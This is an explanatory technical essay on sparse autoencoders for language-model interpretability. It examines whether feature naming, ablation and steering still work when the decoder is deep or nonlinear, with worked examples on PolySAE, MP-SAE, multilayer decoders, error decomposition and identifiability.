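# Do feature-based interpretability methods work with deep nonlinear decoders?

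## Feature dictionaries and what a linear decoder provides

Feature-based interpretability methods describe what happens inside a neural network in terms of parts called features. A language model turns each token of text (a word or a piece of one) into a long vector of numbers and passes that vector through a stack of layers, each of which changes it. The vector at one layer and one token is called an activation. Its individual numbers seldom mean much alone, so researchers train a second network to rewrite the activation as a combination of features, nearly all of which are zero on any one input. This network's decoder turns the feature values back into an activation. The standard decoder is linear, which means it multiplies each feature's value by a fixed vector and adds up the results. Analysts name features, delete them and increase their values, and much of the reasoning behind these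 practices relies on this sum. A decoder can also be nonlinear, with several layers of its own. Few experiments have tried these practices on nonlinear decoders, so it is largely unknown which of them still work.

### Superposition

The separate entries of an activation, called neurons, can sometimes be interpreted individually. Some neurons in image classifiers respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve or a dog's snout. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observe in *Toy Models of Superposition* that this seems rare in large language models, where many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that once features outnumber neurons, each feature cannot have its own neuron.

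Features can outnumber dimensions because their directions need not be exactly perpendicular. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Because these directions overlap slightly, measuring along one feature's direction also picks up a little of the others, which is called interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so each pair has an inner product of −½. If only one feature is active, with positive value t, measuring along the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU, the function max(0, s) that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes both false readings, so three features fit into two dimensions without error. But if all three are equally active,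 their directions cancel, and the activation is the same as when none is active.

Superposition works only when features are sparse, that is, rarely active together. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to represent five features in two dimensions. With dense features, the networks kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity they stored four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90% they stored all five as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues say it is unclear how far this carries over to real networks.

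### The linear representation hypothesis

All of this treats a feature as a direction. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks actually store features this way, so that an activation is z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + …, where each z is a feature's value and each w is a fixed vector. The step from values to activation has to be linear, but the values can be complicated nonlinear functions of the text.

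The evidence that language models represent features as linear directions is mixed. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list findings of linear representations for film-review sentiment, latitude and longitude, and political leaning, among others. Their counterexamples include days of the week, which lie on a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and the numbers in two-digit addition, which lie on a spiral in three other models. These cases contradict the strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls that version "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. The weak version, that some features are directions, is close to unfalsifiable because a defender can always say that a counterexample is not one of those features.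 Lee and colleagues would prefer that researchers test the claim for one feature in one model, at one layer and on one dataset.

Whether a representation is linear also depends on what one counts as a feature. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on OthelloGPT, a network trained on the moves of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers reached only 62–75% accuracy when trained to tell white stones from black, but 99% when trained to tell whether a stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Elhage and colleagues concede that one can redescribe a nonlinear representation as a linear one with more exotic features. Designing a decoder involves the same trade-off between simple features and linearity. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the word "Starbucks". A linear decoder can give Starbucks its own feature, or it can add a "star"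 feature to a "coffee" feature, in which case it cannot distinguish the company from a text that merely mentions both. A nonlinear decoder can keep the two simple features and make that distinction itself.

### The standard sparse autoencoder

In practice nobody knows a trained model's features in advance, and researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Given an activation x, the encoder computes a code z with one entry per feature:

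z = ReLU(Ex + e)

Here E is a matrix and e a vector of offsets. The decoder then builds a reconstruction x̂ of the activation:

x̂ = b + Dz = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

The vector b is a constant bias, and the columns d₁, …, dₙ of the matrix D are the decoder directions, which together make up the dictionary. The difference x − x̂ is the error term. Training adjusts E, e, D and b so as to minimise, on average over a large sample of activations, the loss

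‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁‖d₁‖ + … + zₙ‖dₙ‖)

The squared distance penalises bad reconstructions, the sum after λ (an L1 penalty) penalises active features, and λ sets the balance between them. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used this form in *Scaling Monosemanticity* on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The penalty includes the lengths ‖dᵢ‖ because, without them, training could divide every feature value by ten and multiply every direction by ten, which would cut the penalty to a tenth without changing the reconstruction. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, prevent this by holding every direction at length one instead.

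The L1 penalty causes shrinkage, which means it pulls the values of active features below what the best reconstruction needs. Later designs therefore change the sparsity step. A top-k step keeps the k largest entries of the code and zeroes the others. A JumpReLU zeroes entries below a learned threshold and leaves larger ones unchanged. It is trained with a penalty on the number of active features (the L0 penalty) instead of their size. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained JumpReLU SAEs on three Qwen3 models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. The decoder is still the same weighted sum in all of these designs.

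Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, so up to 35% may be in the error term. About 2% of the features in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest were dead, meaning inactive over a sample of ten million tokens. A feature here is a coordinate of the code. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use the word in the same way and add that a learned feature is not necessarily interpretable.

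### Four properties of the linear sum

Four properties follow from the equation for x̂:

- Each feature has one fixed direction, dᵢ.
- The contributions of different features add.
- A feature's contribution scales with its activation, so doubling zᵢ doubles zᵢdᵢ.
- An edit to one feature changes the reconstruction by the same amount whatever else is active.

If two features have directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and there is no bias, the code (2, 1) decodes to 2·(1, 0) + 1·(0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8). Setting feature 1 to zero subtracts (2, 0) and leaves (0.6, 0.8). Halving feature 1 instead would subtract (1, 0). The table repeats the removal at other values of feature 2. Its last column is for a hypothetical neuron in the next layer of the studied model, one that computes ReLU(s − 2) from the first coordinate s.

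| Code | Reconstruction | Without feature 1 | Change in reconstruction | Later neuron, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | −(2, 0) | 0 → 0 |
| (2, 1) | (2.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | −(2, 0) | 0.6 → 0 |
| (2, 5) | (5, 4) | (3, 4) | −(2, 0) | 3 → 1 |

The ablation always subtracts (2, 0) from the reconstruction, but it lowers the neuron's output by 0, 0.6 or 2, depending on feature 2. The four properties apply only to the reconstruction, which the studied model then processes through its own nonlinear layers. The model's outputs are therefore not additive in the features, even when the decoder is linear. If an ablation's effect on the model's output varies with context, that alone is not evidence of a nonlinear decoder.

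Reconstructions that are about equally close to the true activations can also differ in how well they preserve the model's behaviour. He and colleagues measured both closeness and behaviour on Qwen3-1.7B. To measure behaviour, they replaced the true activations with reconstructions and recorded how much the model's predictions worsened. Allowing more active features barely changed the variance explained but generally brought the predictions closer to normal.

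The properties hold only for a given code. The encoder that produces the code is nonlinear, so editing the activation directly and then running the encoder again may change other features as well.

### Depth and nonlinearity in the decoder

A deep decoder has at least one hidden nonlinear layer between code and reconstruction. With two hidden layers it can take the form

x̂ = W₃ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁z + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

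where the W's are matrices and the b's are bias vectors. Abraham, in *deep sparse autoencoders yield interpretable features too*, trained one with a single hidden layer of 1,536 units between a code of 24,576 features and the activations of GPT-2 small.

The ReLUs make all the difference here. Remove the one between two layers and, as the textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) shows in a line of algebra, the layers collapse into one:

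W₂(W₁z + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)z + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

The result is a matrix times the code plus a constant, which is a standard linear decoder with the columns of W₂W₁ as its decoder directions. The same holds for any number of layers, so depth alone preserves all four properties. It can also make the decoder less expressive. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) gives the extreme example of a hidden layer with a single neuron, which reduces the code to one number. Every decoder direction would then lie along the same line.

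When the decoder has ReLUs, a feature's contribution can depend on which other features are active. In the textbook's example of this kind of dependence, a bank wants to treat an income of 1,500 as low except when the client is under 30. A linear score can't express that rule, because a change in income shifts the score by the same amount at every age. An interaction is the part of a decoder's reconstruction that appears only when two or more features are active together.

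A deep decoder built from ReLUs keeps some linear structure, because it computes a continuous, piecewise linear function, as *On the Number of Linear Functions Composing Deep Neural Network* (2020) describes. The space of codes divides into regions, and within each region the decoder is a matrix plus a constant. As long as an edit switches no hidden ReLU on or off, it has a fixed direction and scales as before. A feature's local effect is the derivative of the reconstruction with respect to that feature at a particular code. This effect is dᵢ everywhere for a linear decoder, but it can change from region to region for a deep one. A large edit, such as removing a feature, may cross several regions.

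### Decoders and readouts

Much of the literature uses "decoder" for a map in the opposite direction, from an activation to a feature's value or a label. Shi and colleagues do so throughout, so the encoder of a ReLU SAE counts as a decoder in their terms. "Readout" and "probe" are unambiguous names for such a map. A readout and a decoder can differ in linearity, so a finding about nonlinear readouts does not automatically apply to nonlinear decoders.

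In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) formally distinguish linear representation from linear accessibility. Linear representation means that the activation is a weighted sum of feature vectors. Linear accessibility means that a linear probe can recover each feature's value from the activation. In the two-feature example above, projecting the reconstruction (2.6, 0.8) onto d₁ gives 2.6 although feature 1 has value 2, because d₂ overlaps with d₁. The probe vector (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to d₂, gives exactly 2. The probe vector that recovers a feature's value can therefore differ from the feature's own vector.

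With more features than dimensions, accurate linear probes may not exist. Shi and colleagues store two on-or-off features in a single number, h = z₁ − z₂, where each feature is active independently with probability p. The best linear readout explains half of each feature's variance, however small p is. A nonlinear readout that uses ReLU(h) for feature 1 and ReLU(−h) for feature 2 fails only when both are active. It explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 95% at p = 0.05. The map from features to activation is still linear, and only the readout needs a nonlinearity. A linear probe's poor score therefore does not show that a feature is absent, and is not by itself a reason to prefer a nonlinear decoder.

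Garg and colleagues compare the widths needed to recover every code with at most k active features. If any readout is allowed, a width that grows roughly in proportion to k is enough. Linear readouts need a width that grows almost as k², and adding a bias and an activation function to each linear probe does not significantly reduce it. Their theorem applies to readouts that must be accurate on every sparse code, whereas the ReLU readout just described scores well on average because its failures are rare.

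### What analysts do with features

Naming a feature means describing what the inputs that activate it have in common, as Templeton and colleagues did for a feature that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Prediction means using the features active on an input to forecast the reconstruction or the model's output. Ablation means setting a feature to zero, or to its average value, and observing what changes. Patching means replacing a feature's value with its value on another input. Steering means raising or lowering a feature, or adding its direction to the activation, to change the model's behaviour. He and colleagues used steering to push Qwen3 models towards refusing requests.

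Naming a feature requires only the encoder, because it depends on when the feature is active. The interventions pass through the decoder and test whether the model uses the information. Lee and colleagues stress this difference because a feature can be perfectly readable from an activation and still play no part in producing the output. The two ways of steering are interchangeable under a linear decoder, where raising feature i by 3 adds exactly 3dᵢ to the reconstruction. With a nonlinear decoder, there may be no single dᵢ to add.

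## Choosing a nonlinear decoder

With a linear decoder, an analyst can predict how an edit will change the reconstruction. The usual reason to choose a nonlinear decoder instead is that networks may combine simple concepts in ways that a sum cannot express. Koromilas and colleagues designed PolySAE, an SAE whose decoder multiplies features together, for this reason.

### The argument from compounds

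Written out step by step, the argument behind their Starbucks example is:

1. Under a linear decoder, a "star" feature and a "coffee" feature can only add multiples of their own two directions, so every reconstruction from these two features lies in one plane.
2. The activation for "Starbucks" has a component outside that plane, because the company is more than a star plus coffee.
3. A linear decoder must therefore either give Starbucks its own feature or leave that component out.
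4. A dedicated feature shows that the company is present, but not what the network composed it from.
5. A decoder with a term that depends on both features at once can supply the missing component and keep the two simple features.

Step 1 is algebra. Step 2 is an empirical claim, and Koromilas and colleagues support it mainly with examples from linguistics: "administrators" is more than a stem and a suffix, and nobody can work out the meaning of "kick the bucket" from its words. These facts about language don't show whether a network composes its activation for a word from the activations for the word's parts. "Starbucks" is not an obvious case, since the star is only in the spelling. Step 3 also leaves out the possibility that a linear decoder could add up different features, such as "company" and "coffee". In one of the paper's examples, the feature listed for a standard SAE on "Starbucks"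 responds to Apple and Google.

The main reply is that a wide enough linear dictionary can also represent the compounds. Suppose activations have three coordinates, for star, coffee and the Starbucks brand, and the brand coordinate is the product of the other two. A decoder with a product term turns the code (z₁, z₂) into (z₁, z₂, z₁z₂). A linear decoder with a third feature, whose value is z₁z₂ and whose direction is (0, 0, 1), gives exactly the same reconstruction. Koromilas and colleagues accept that a large dictionary can store morphemes, words and phrases side by side, and that it then reconstructs well and supports interventions. They object that nobody can break its Starbucks feature down into parts.

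The dispute is therefore about dictionary size, sparsity and recovering constituents, not about what a linear decoder can reconstruct. A linear dictionary needs features only for the compounds that matter for the model, and these may be few. A feature for every pair would make the dictionary enormous, since 16,384 features form about 134 million pairs. Its codes would also no longer be sparse, since an input with 64 active features has 2,016 active pairs.

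A product term can distinguish the company from a chance co-occurrence of the coffee and star features only if the encoder gives the two inputs different codes, because any decoder, linear or not, maps identical codes to identical reconstructions. If a sentence about drinking coffee under the stars activated both features as strongly as the company's name does, the product term would add the brand component there too.

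### Linear and nonlinear error

Another argument starts from what standard SAEs fail to reconstruct. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) split this error into two parts in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They used existing SAEs with linear decoders for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For an activation x and its reconstruction x̂, the error is x − x̂. They fitted a matrix B on 150,000 activations so that Bx predicts the error as closely as possible, then tested it on another 97,000. They call Bx the linear error and the rest the nonlinear error.

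The linear part was surprisingly large. B predicted 15% to 72% of the variance of the error vector, depending on the SAE, and typically about half. A linear probe on the activation did even better at predicting the error's squared length, explaining 70–95% of the variance for most SAEs.

Widening the dictionary shrank the linear error, as one would expect if that error contains features the smaller SAE had not learned. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear error stayed at a roughly constant share of the activations' variance across a wide range of dictionary sizes when the number of active features was fixed. It fell somewhat with width in other layers, and it fell when the SAE could use more active features.

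An error that remains when a linear dictionary is widened may not call for a nonlinear decoder, even if the error is classed as nonlinear. That label describes how the error relates to the activation x, whereas a nonlinear decoder is nonlinear in the code z. In the Starbucks example, an SAE that has only the star and coffee features misses (0, 0, z₁z₂). This error is a product of two features, but it is also the third coordinate of x, which a matrix can copy, so the split would count it as linear error. The copy would be less exact with many overlapping directions, but a small nonlinear error still would not rule out that features multiply, and a large one would not show that they do.

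Engels and colleagues suspect that most of the nonlinear error comes from the SAE itself. They describe the error term as a combination of features the SAE has not learned, a dense component that no sparse sum can capture, and "introduced" error, which arises when the SAE gets the values or directions of its learned features slightly wrong. Because the encoder is nonlinear, its mistakes may not be a linear function of x. To check this, they fed an SAE its own reconstructions, which are sparse sums of known directions, and added noise to either the inputs or the outputs. Output noise simulates introduced error. The estimate of introduced error correlated strongly with this noise (0.90) and only weakly with the input noise (0.14). The method did not behave as expected on sums of random vectors, so it seems to depend on the structure of SAE features.

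Their other experiments are consistent with the nonlinear error containing few undiscovered features. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of that error's variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear error. The features of the SAE trained on the nonlinear error also scored about five percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. The nonlinear error still affects the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear error back to the reconstruction, the predictions recovered roughly in proportion to the size of the error added.

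They also kept the decoder fixed and used a search algorithm, gradient pursuit, to find a better code for each activation. Total unexplained variance fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear error stayed almost the same. This suggests that poor encoding is not the whole explanation, although a better code would not correct slightly wrong decoder directions. Linear maps from the SAE reconstructions of earlier model components predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error. Neither method used a nonlinear decoder, so whether one would reduce this error is an open question.

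### Nonlinearity in the encoder or the decoder

The nonlinearity can go into the encoder, the decoder or both. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, put it in the encoder: their MP-SAE finds features one after another but keeps a linear decoder. PolySAE has a standard encoder and a polynomial decoder. Evtimova and LeCun (2021), in *Sparse Coding with Multi-layer Decoders using Variance Regularization*, used a decoder with a hidden ReLU layer, as Abraham later did for GPT-2 small. (Bilinear autoencoders also multiply, but they multiply entries of the activation instead of learned features.)

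| Design | Encoder | Decoder | Can one list the decoder's interactions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | Matrix, then a sparsity step | Linear | There are none |
| MP-SAE | Step-by-step search | Linear | There are none |
| PolySAE | Matrix, then a sparsity step | Polynomial of degree three | Yes, with fixed coefficients for pairs and triples |
| Multilayer SAE | Several ReLU steps | At least one hidden ReLU layer | Not as fixed coefficients |

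In an example of the last row, a hidden layer with three units computes z₁, z₂ and ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 1), and the decoder outputs them as star, coffee and brand. The code (1, 1) gives (1, 1, 1), while (1, 0) and (0, 1) give no brand component, so the interaction has size 1. At (2, 2) the brand component is 3 and each feature alone would produce 1, so the interaction is again 1. A product term would have grown from 1 to 4. At (0.5, 0.5) the ReLU decoder has no interaction. The size of the interaction depends on where in the code space it is measured, and with more hidden units it can also depend on every other active feature.

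MP-SAE avoids this difficulty by adapting matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing. The encoder finds the decoder direction that has the largest inner product with the activation and uses that inner product as the feature's value. It then subtracts the feature's contribution from the activation and repeats the procedure on what is left.

With the directions used earlier, d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), the code (2, 1) produces the activation (2.6, 0.8). The activation's inner products with the two directions are 2.6 and 2.2, so the encoder selects feature 1 with value 2.6. That leaves (0, 0.8), whose inner product with d₂ is 0.64. After two steps, the encoder's code is (2.6, 0.64) instead of (2, 1), and the squared error has dropped from 7.4 to 0.23. The search is greedy, meaning it takes the best single step each time and can miss the best combination.

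Feature 2 received 0.64 instead of 2.2 because feature 1 had already accounted for part of the activation. A feature's value therefore depends on which features were selected before it, so MP-SAE can find features that no single linear map could extract from the activation. Costa and colleagues designed it for hierarchies, where a specific concept such as a breed adds something to a general one such as "dog". In a synthetic test with 20 concepts in a two-level tree, MP-SAE was the only one of four SAE types to recover the relations within and between levels, although it too did worse when concepts within a level overlapped heavily. It explained more variance than standard SAEs at equal sparsity on four vision models, including CLIP and DINOv2. It also keeps improving when it takes more steps than in training, while top-k SAEs can get worse when k is changed.

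These results show that a better encoder can achieve some of what might seem to require a nonlinear decoder. Costa and colleagues suggest that MP-SAE may capture part of the nonlinear error, and they call their reconstruction results indirect evidence for this. The near-failure of gradient pursuit on Gemma does not directly contradict these results, because the decoder was fixed in that experiment, whereas MP-SAE learns its directions together with the search. The evidence for MP-SAE comes mostly from images, with only preliminary results on language, and Costa and colleagues do not claim that it is a better design in general. MP-SAE's advantage for an analyst who wants to edit features is that all four properties of the linear sum still hold.

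### How PolySAE's decoder works

PolySAE starts from the linear decoder and adds a term for every pair and every triple of features:

x̂ = b + Σ aᵢzᵢ + λ₂ Σ bᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + λ₃ Σ gᵢⱼₖzᵢzⱼzₖ

Here aᵢ, bᵢⱼ and gᵢⱼₖ are vectors of the same length as the activation, and λ₂ and λ₃ are learned numbers that scale the quadratic and cubic terms. If both are zero, the decoder is the standard linear one. Learning all these vectors separately would take too many parameters. For GPT-2 Small, whose activations have length 768, a decoder with 16,384 features would need 768 × 16,384², or about 206 billion, parameters for the quadratic term alone.

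PolySAE therefore first compresses the code. A matrix U with one row per feature turns z into a shorter vector q = Uᵀz, which has 768 entries for GPT-2 Small. All three terms use this same projection:

x̂ = b + C₁q + λ₂C₂(q₁², …, q₆₄²) + λ₃C₃(q₁³, …, q₆₄³)

The matrices C₁, C₂ and C₃ map back to the activation. The linear term uses all of q, and its decoder directions are the columns of C₁Uᵀ. The quadratic and cubic terms use only the first 64 entries of q, on the assumption that interactions need fewer dimensions than features do.

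The formula contains squares but no explicit products of different features. The products appear on expanding the squares. Take two features, and let q₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and q₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2. Then

q₁² − q₂² = 2z₁z₂

If C₂ multiplies q₁² by (0, 0, ½) and q₂² by (0, 0, −½), and λ₂ is 1, the quadratic term is (0, 0, z₁z₂), which is the brand component from the Starbucks example. In general, the quadratic contribution of features i and j together is

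2λ₂zᵢzⱼ(uᵢ₁uⱼ₁c₁ + … + uᵢ₆₄uⱼ₆₄c₆₄)

where uᵢᵣ is the entry of U for feature i in column r, and cᵣ is column r of C₂. An analyst can compute this for any pair directly from the trained weights. The price is that all 134 million pairs share the same 64 vectors, so training cannot adjust each interaction independently.

The squares of single features cancelled in this example, but they do not in general. A feature on its own can contribute terms in zᵢ² and zᵢ³ as well as zᵢ, so doubling it may not double its contribution. PolySAE can therefore lose the scaling property even on an input where no features interact.

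Training also keeps the columns of U orthonormal, meaning they have length one and are perpendicular to one another. Gradient steps disturb this, so a standard matrix factorisation (the QR decomposition) restores it after each one. The constraint prevents two columns from duplicating each other. Because q is as long as the activation, C₁Uᵀ can still equal any linear dictionary, so the constraint does not restrict the linear part.

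The nonlinear decoder adds only about 2.7% to the parameter count of a standard SAE, which has 25.2 million parameters including its encoder. U has about 12.6 million parameters, the same as an ordinary decoder for GPT-2 Small. C₁ adds 590,000, and C₂ and C₃ add 49,000 each.

Koromilas and colleagues tested these choices on GPT-2 Small by adding them one at a time. They measured reconstruction error and a probing score for how well single features identify labelled categories of text. A full-rank polynomial decoder with 37.7 million parameters had an error of 0.58 and a score of 76.0. The low-rank version, with 13.3 million parameters, lowered the error to 0.53 but also lowered the score to 75.0. Orthonormality seems to help probing but slightly worsen reconstruction, since adding it raised the score to 77.9 and the error to 0.55.

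### PolySAE's reconstructions

If products of features were a large part of what linear decoders miss, PolySAE should reconstruct activations better with the same number of active features. Koromilas and colleagues compared it with standard SAEs in 12 configurations, using four language models with three sparsity steps each, always with 16,384 features and K = 64. The sparsity steps were top-k; BatchTopK, which selects the largest values across a whole batch; and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size together. The table gives the mean squared error of the standard SAE, then of PolySAE. Errors in different rows are not comparable because the models' activations differ in scale.

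| Model | Top-k | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.53 → 0.54 | 0.60 → 0.58 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.03 → 0.04 | 0.03 → 0.04 | 0.04 → 0.04 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.23 → 0.23 | 0.22 → 0.23 | 0.24 → 0.23 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.59 → 1.65 | 1.58 → 1.68 | 1.69 → 1.64 |

PolySAE's error is higher in seven configurations, equal in two and lower in three. All three improvements occur with Matryoshka. Most differences are a few per cent, and the apparent jump for Pythia-410M may be mostly due to rounding.

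The effect on the models' predictions is even smaller. Cross-entropy recovery measures how much of a model's predictive performance remains when the reconstruction replaces the true activation, with 1 meaning no loss. PolySAE's recovery is lower than the standard SAE's in five configurations, equal in four and higher in three, and the difference is never more than 0.003.

The paper fairly describes the reconstruction errors as "comparable". But the polynomial decoder includes the linear one as a special case, so with ideal training it would fit its training data at least as well. Its higher errors must therefore come from imperfect training or from differences between the training data and the held-out test data. Either way, the reconstruction results provide no evidence that these models' activations need product terms. The case for PolySAE depends on its probing scores, the meaning of its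 interactions and its steering test.

### Shrinking codes in multilayer decoders

A multilayer decoder brings a training problem of its own when the sparsity penalty charges for the size of the features, as an L1 penalty does. With a linear decoder, holding the decoder directions at length one stops training from shrinking the code and enlarging the dictionary to compensate. A decoder with a hidden layer offers more ways around the penalty. Its reconstruction is

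x̂ = W₂ ReLU(W₁z + b₁)

and multiplying W₁ by ten compensates for a code ten times smaller. Holding the columns of W₁ at length one does not help on its own. Because ReLU(s/10) = ReLU(s)/10, training can shrink z and b₁ together and multiply W₂ by ten instead.

One can hold the columns of both matrices at length one, as Evtimova and LeCun do for comparison. This limits how much the features can shrink but does not remove the incentive to shrink them. With m hidden units, a feature of value 1 can change the output by as much as √m if it spreads evenly over the hidden units and their columns in W₂ all point the same way. Training can then lower the penalty by aligning columns, without finding better features.

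Evtimova and LeCun leave the decoder's weights free and regulate the code instead. For each feature they compute the standard deviation sⱼ of its value over a batch of 250 inputs and add the penalty

β · max(0, T − sⱼ)²

where T is a threshold and β sets the strength. Dividing the code by ten divides every sⱼ by ten, and once a feature falls below T, the penalty pushes its values apart again. The penalty depends only on the code, so it works for a decoder of any depth.

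The two penalties favour features that are active rarely but strongly. Suppose a feature has value a on a fraction p of inputs and is zero otherwise. The L1 penalty is applied to its average, which is pa, and its standard deviation is a√(p(1 − p)). If the standard deviation has to be 1, the average is √(p/(1 − p)). That is 1 for a feature active on half of all inputs, 0.33 for one active on a tenth and 0.1 for one active on a hundredth. With both penalties, making a feature sparser therefore lowers the total much more than shrinking its values does.

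During training, each code depends on the other inputs in its batch, which would be awkward for an analyst. Evtimova and LeCun find the codes by an iterative search of up to 200 steps and train an encoder to predict them. After training, the encoder processes each input on its own.

They tested the method on handwritten digits and small patches of photographs. Without regularisation of the code's variance or the decoder's weights, the codes collapsed with both linear and nonlinear decoders. With variance regularisation, the nonlinear decoder trained successfully, and at high sparsity it reconstructed both kinds of image better than the other models. This result is more favourable than PolySAE's, but the setting is far from language-model interpretability. The codes had fewer features (128 or 256) than the images had pixels (784). The nonlinear decoders also had more layers and parameters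 than the linear ones.

The shrinkage problem arises from penalties on the size of the code. A top-k step fixes the number of active features whatever their values, so shrinking the code has no benefit. PolySAE, which has top-k, BatchTopK and Matryoshka variants, therefore does not need variance regularisation to prevent shrinkage.

### Displaying one feature at a time

With a linear decoder, one can see what a feature contributes by looking at its decoder direction. For image models this is a picture. A multilayer decoder has no such column to look at, so Evtimova and LeCun decode a code eᵢ in which feature i is 1 and every other feature is 0. They subtract the decoder's output for an all-zero code, to remove the effect of the bias, and display

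D(eᵢ) − D(0)

where D stands for the whole decoder. For a linear decoder this is exactly dᵢ.

The pictures from their nonlinear decoders look much like those from linear ones. With a weak sparsity penalty, the digit features are strokes and parts of digits. With a strong penalty, they are closer to whole digits. The photograph features are striped patterns at various angles, which linear dictionaries also learn. The individual features are evidently recognisable, but the resemblance doesn't show how they combine, because each picture is made with only one feature active.

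The feature displays for the ReLU decoder in the Starbucks example omit the brand component, which the decoder adds when both features are at 1. The display for star is (1, 0, 0) and the display for coffee is (0, 1, 0). A linear decoder with the same two columns would produce identical displays but could not represent the brand.

The display also fixes the feature's value at 1. In the same decoder, a star feature at 2 gives (2, 0, 1), so it produces the brand component without any coffee. Decoding each feature at several values from its usual range would reveal such changes, but it would still miss interactions between features.

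Codes with one active feature are also unlike those the decoder was trained on. Two of the nonlinear digit models that Evtimova and LeCun display average about 10 and 53 active features out of 128. A more informative display compares the decoder's output for a real image's code with and without the feature. This includes the feature's interactions with the other active features, but the result differs from image to image.

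## Checking whether the data determine the features

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations accurately from sparse codes even when its features mean nothing. The risk is greater with a deep decoder because it can represent structure in the data that the features would have to represent if the decoder were linear. In the extreme case, a deep decoder can reconstruct an entire dataset from a single feature.

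### One feature for every activation

Number N stored activations in any order and give the i-th one the value i/N on a single feature. A decoder with one hidden layer of N − 1 ReLUs can trace a path of straight segments that passes through the first activation at 1/N, the second at 2/N and so on. For the three activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the codes are 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the decoder is

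x̂ = (1, 0) + (−3, 3) · ReLU(z − 1/3) + (6, −3) · ReLU(z − 2/3)

At z = 1 this gives (1, 0) + (−2, 2) + (2, −1) = (1, 1), as it should. Only one feature is active and the error is zero, but the feature merely numbers the activations. Halving the feature on the third activation gives (0.5, 0.5), the midpoint of the other two, and removing it gives the first activation.

The encoder does not prevent this. Projecting the N activations onto a random direction almost always gives each one a different value, and the decoder can bend at those values instead of at evenly spaced ones. A standard one-layer encoder can compute the projection, and each direction produces a different feature that works equally well.

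With a linear decoder and no bias, one feature can produce only non-negative multiples of its direction, which form a ray. Two features can produce a flat wedge, and k features can produce a flat cone of at most k dimensions. Sparsity therefore limits the reconstructions to a finite collection of flat pieces, which training has to place where the data are. A deep decoder can bend these pieces towards the data.

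Abraham's GPT-2 decoder, with 1,536 hidden units, could fit only 1,537 activations this way, whereas SAE training sets contain millions or billions. New activations would also lie off the path, so error on held-out data would reveal the problem. A more realistic worry is that features mix some concepts and a deep decoder separates them, while error and sparsity look normal.

### Identifiability

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) defines a model as identifiable if different parameters never produce the same distribution of observations. It gives the example of a simulated coin that draws a number from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ and shows heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on μ/σ, so no number of tosses can determine μ and σ separately. An autoencoder's features are identifiable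 if all solutions that fit the data and obey the training constraints agree, apart from harmless differences such as the order and scale of the features.

The classical theory concerns independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent hidden components s from observations x. In the linear case, x = As, where A is a square invertible matrix. If the components are Gaussian, one can rotate them and adjust A to compensate without changing the distribution of x. If they are non-Gaussian, the data determine them up to order, sign and scale.

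This fails when x = f(s) and f can be any smooth invertible function. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, show that there are then always infinitely many solutions. The basic construction, which Darmois published in 1952, works with any two variables, such as height and weight. A person's weight percentile among people of the same height is independent of height, so height and this percentile qualify as the two hidden components. But one could just as well start from weight, or from some smooth combination of the two, and get a different pair. The argument assumes as many components as observed variables, and data points drawn independently of one another. (In causal abstraction, too, an unrestricted map from a network to a hypothesised algorithm can make any algorithm fit.)

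*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a similar result for models that try to give each underlying factor its own coordinate. The proof assumes that there are at least two factors and that their joint density is the product of their individual densities. Infinitely many invertible recodings then leave the distribution of the code unchanged but make every new coordinate depend on every old factor. A decoder that first undoes the recoding produces the same observations, so it is impossible to tell from the observations which code is the original.

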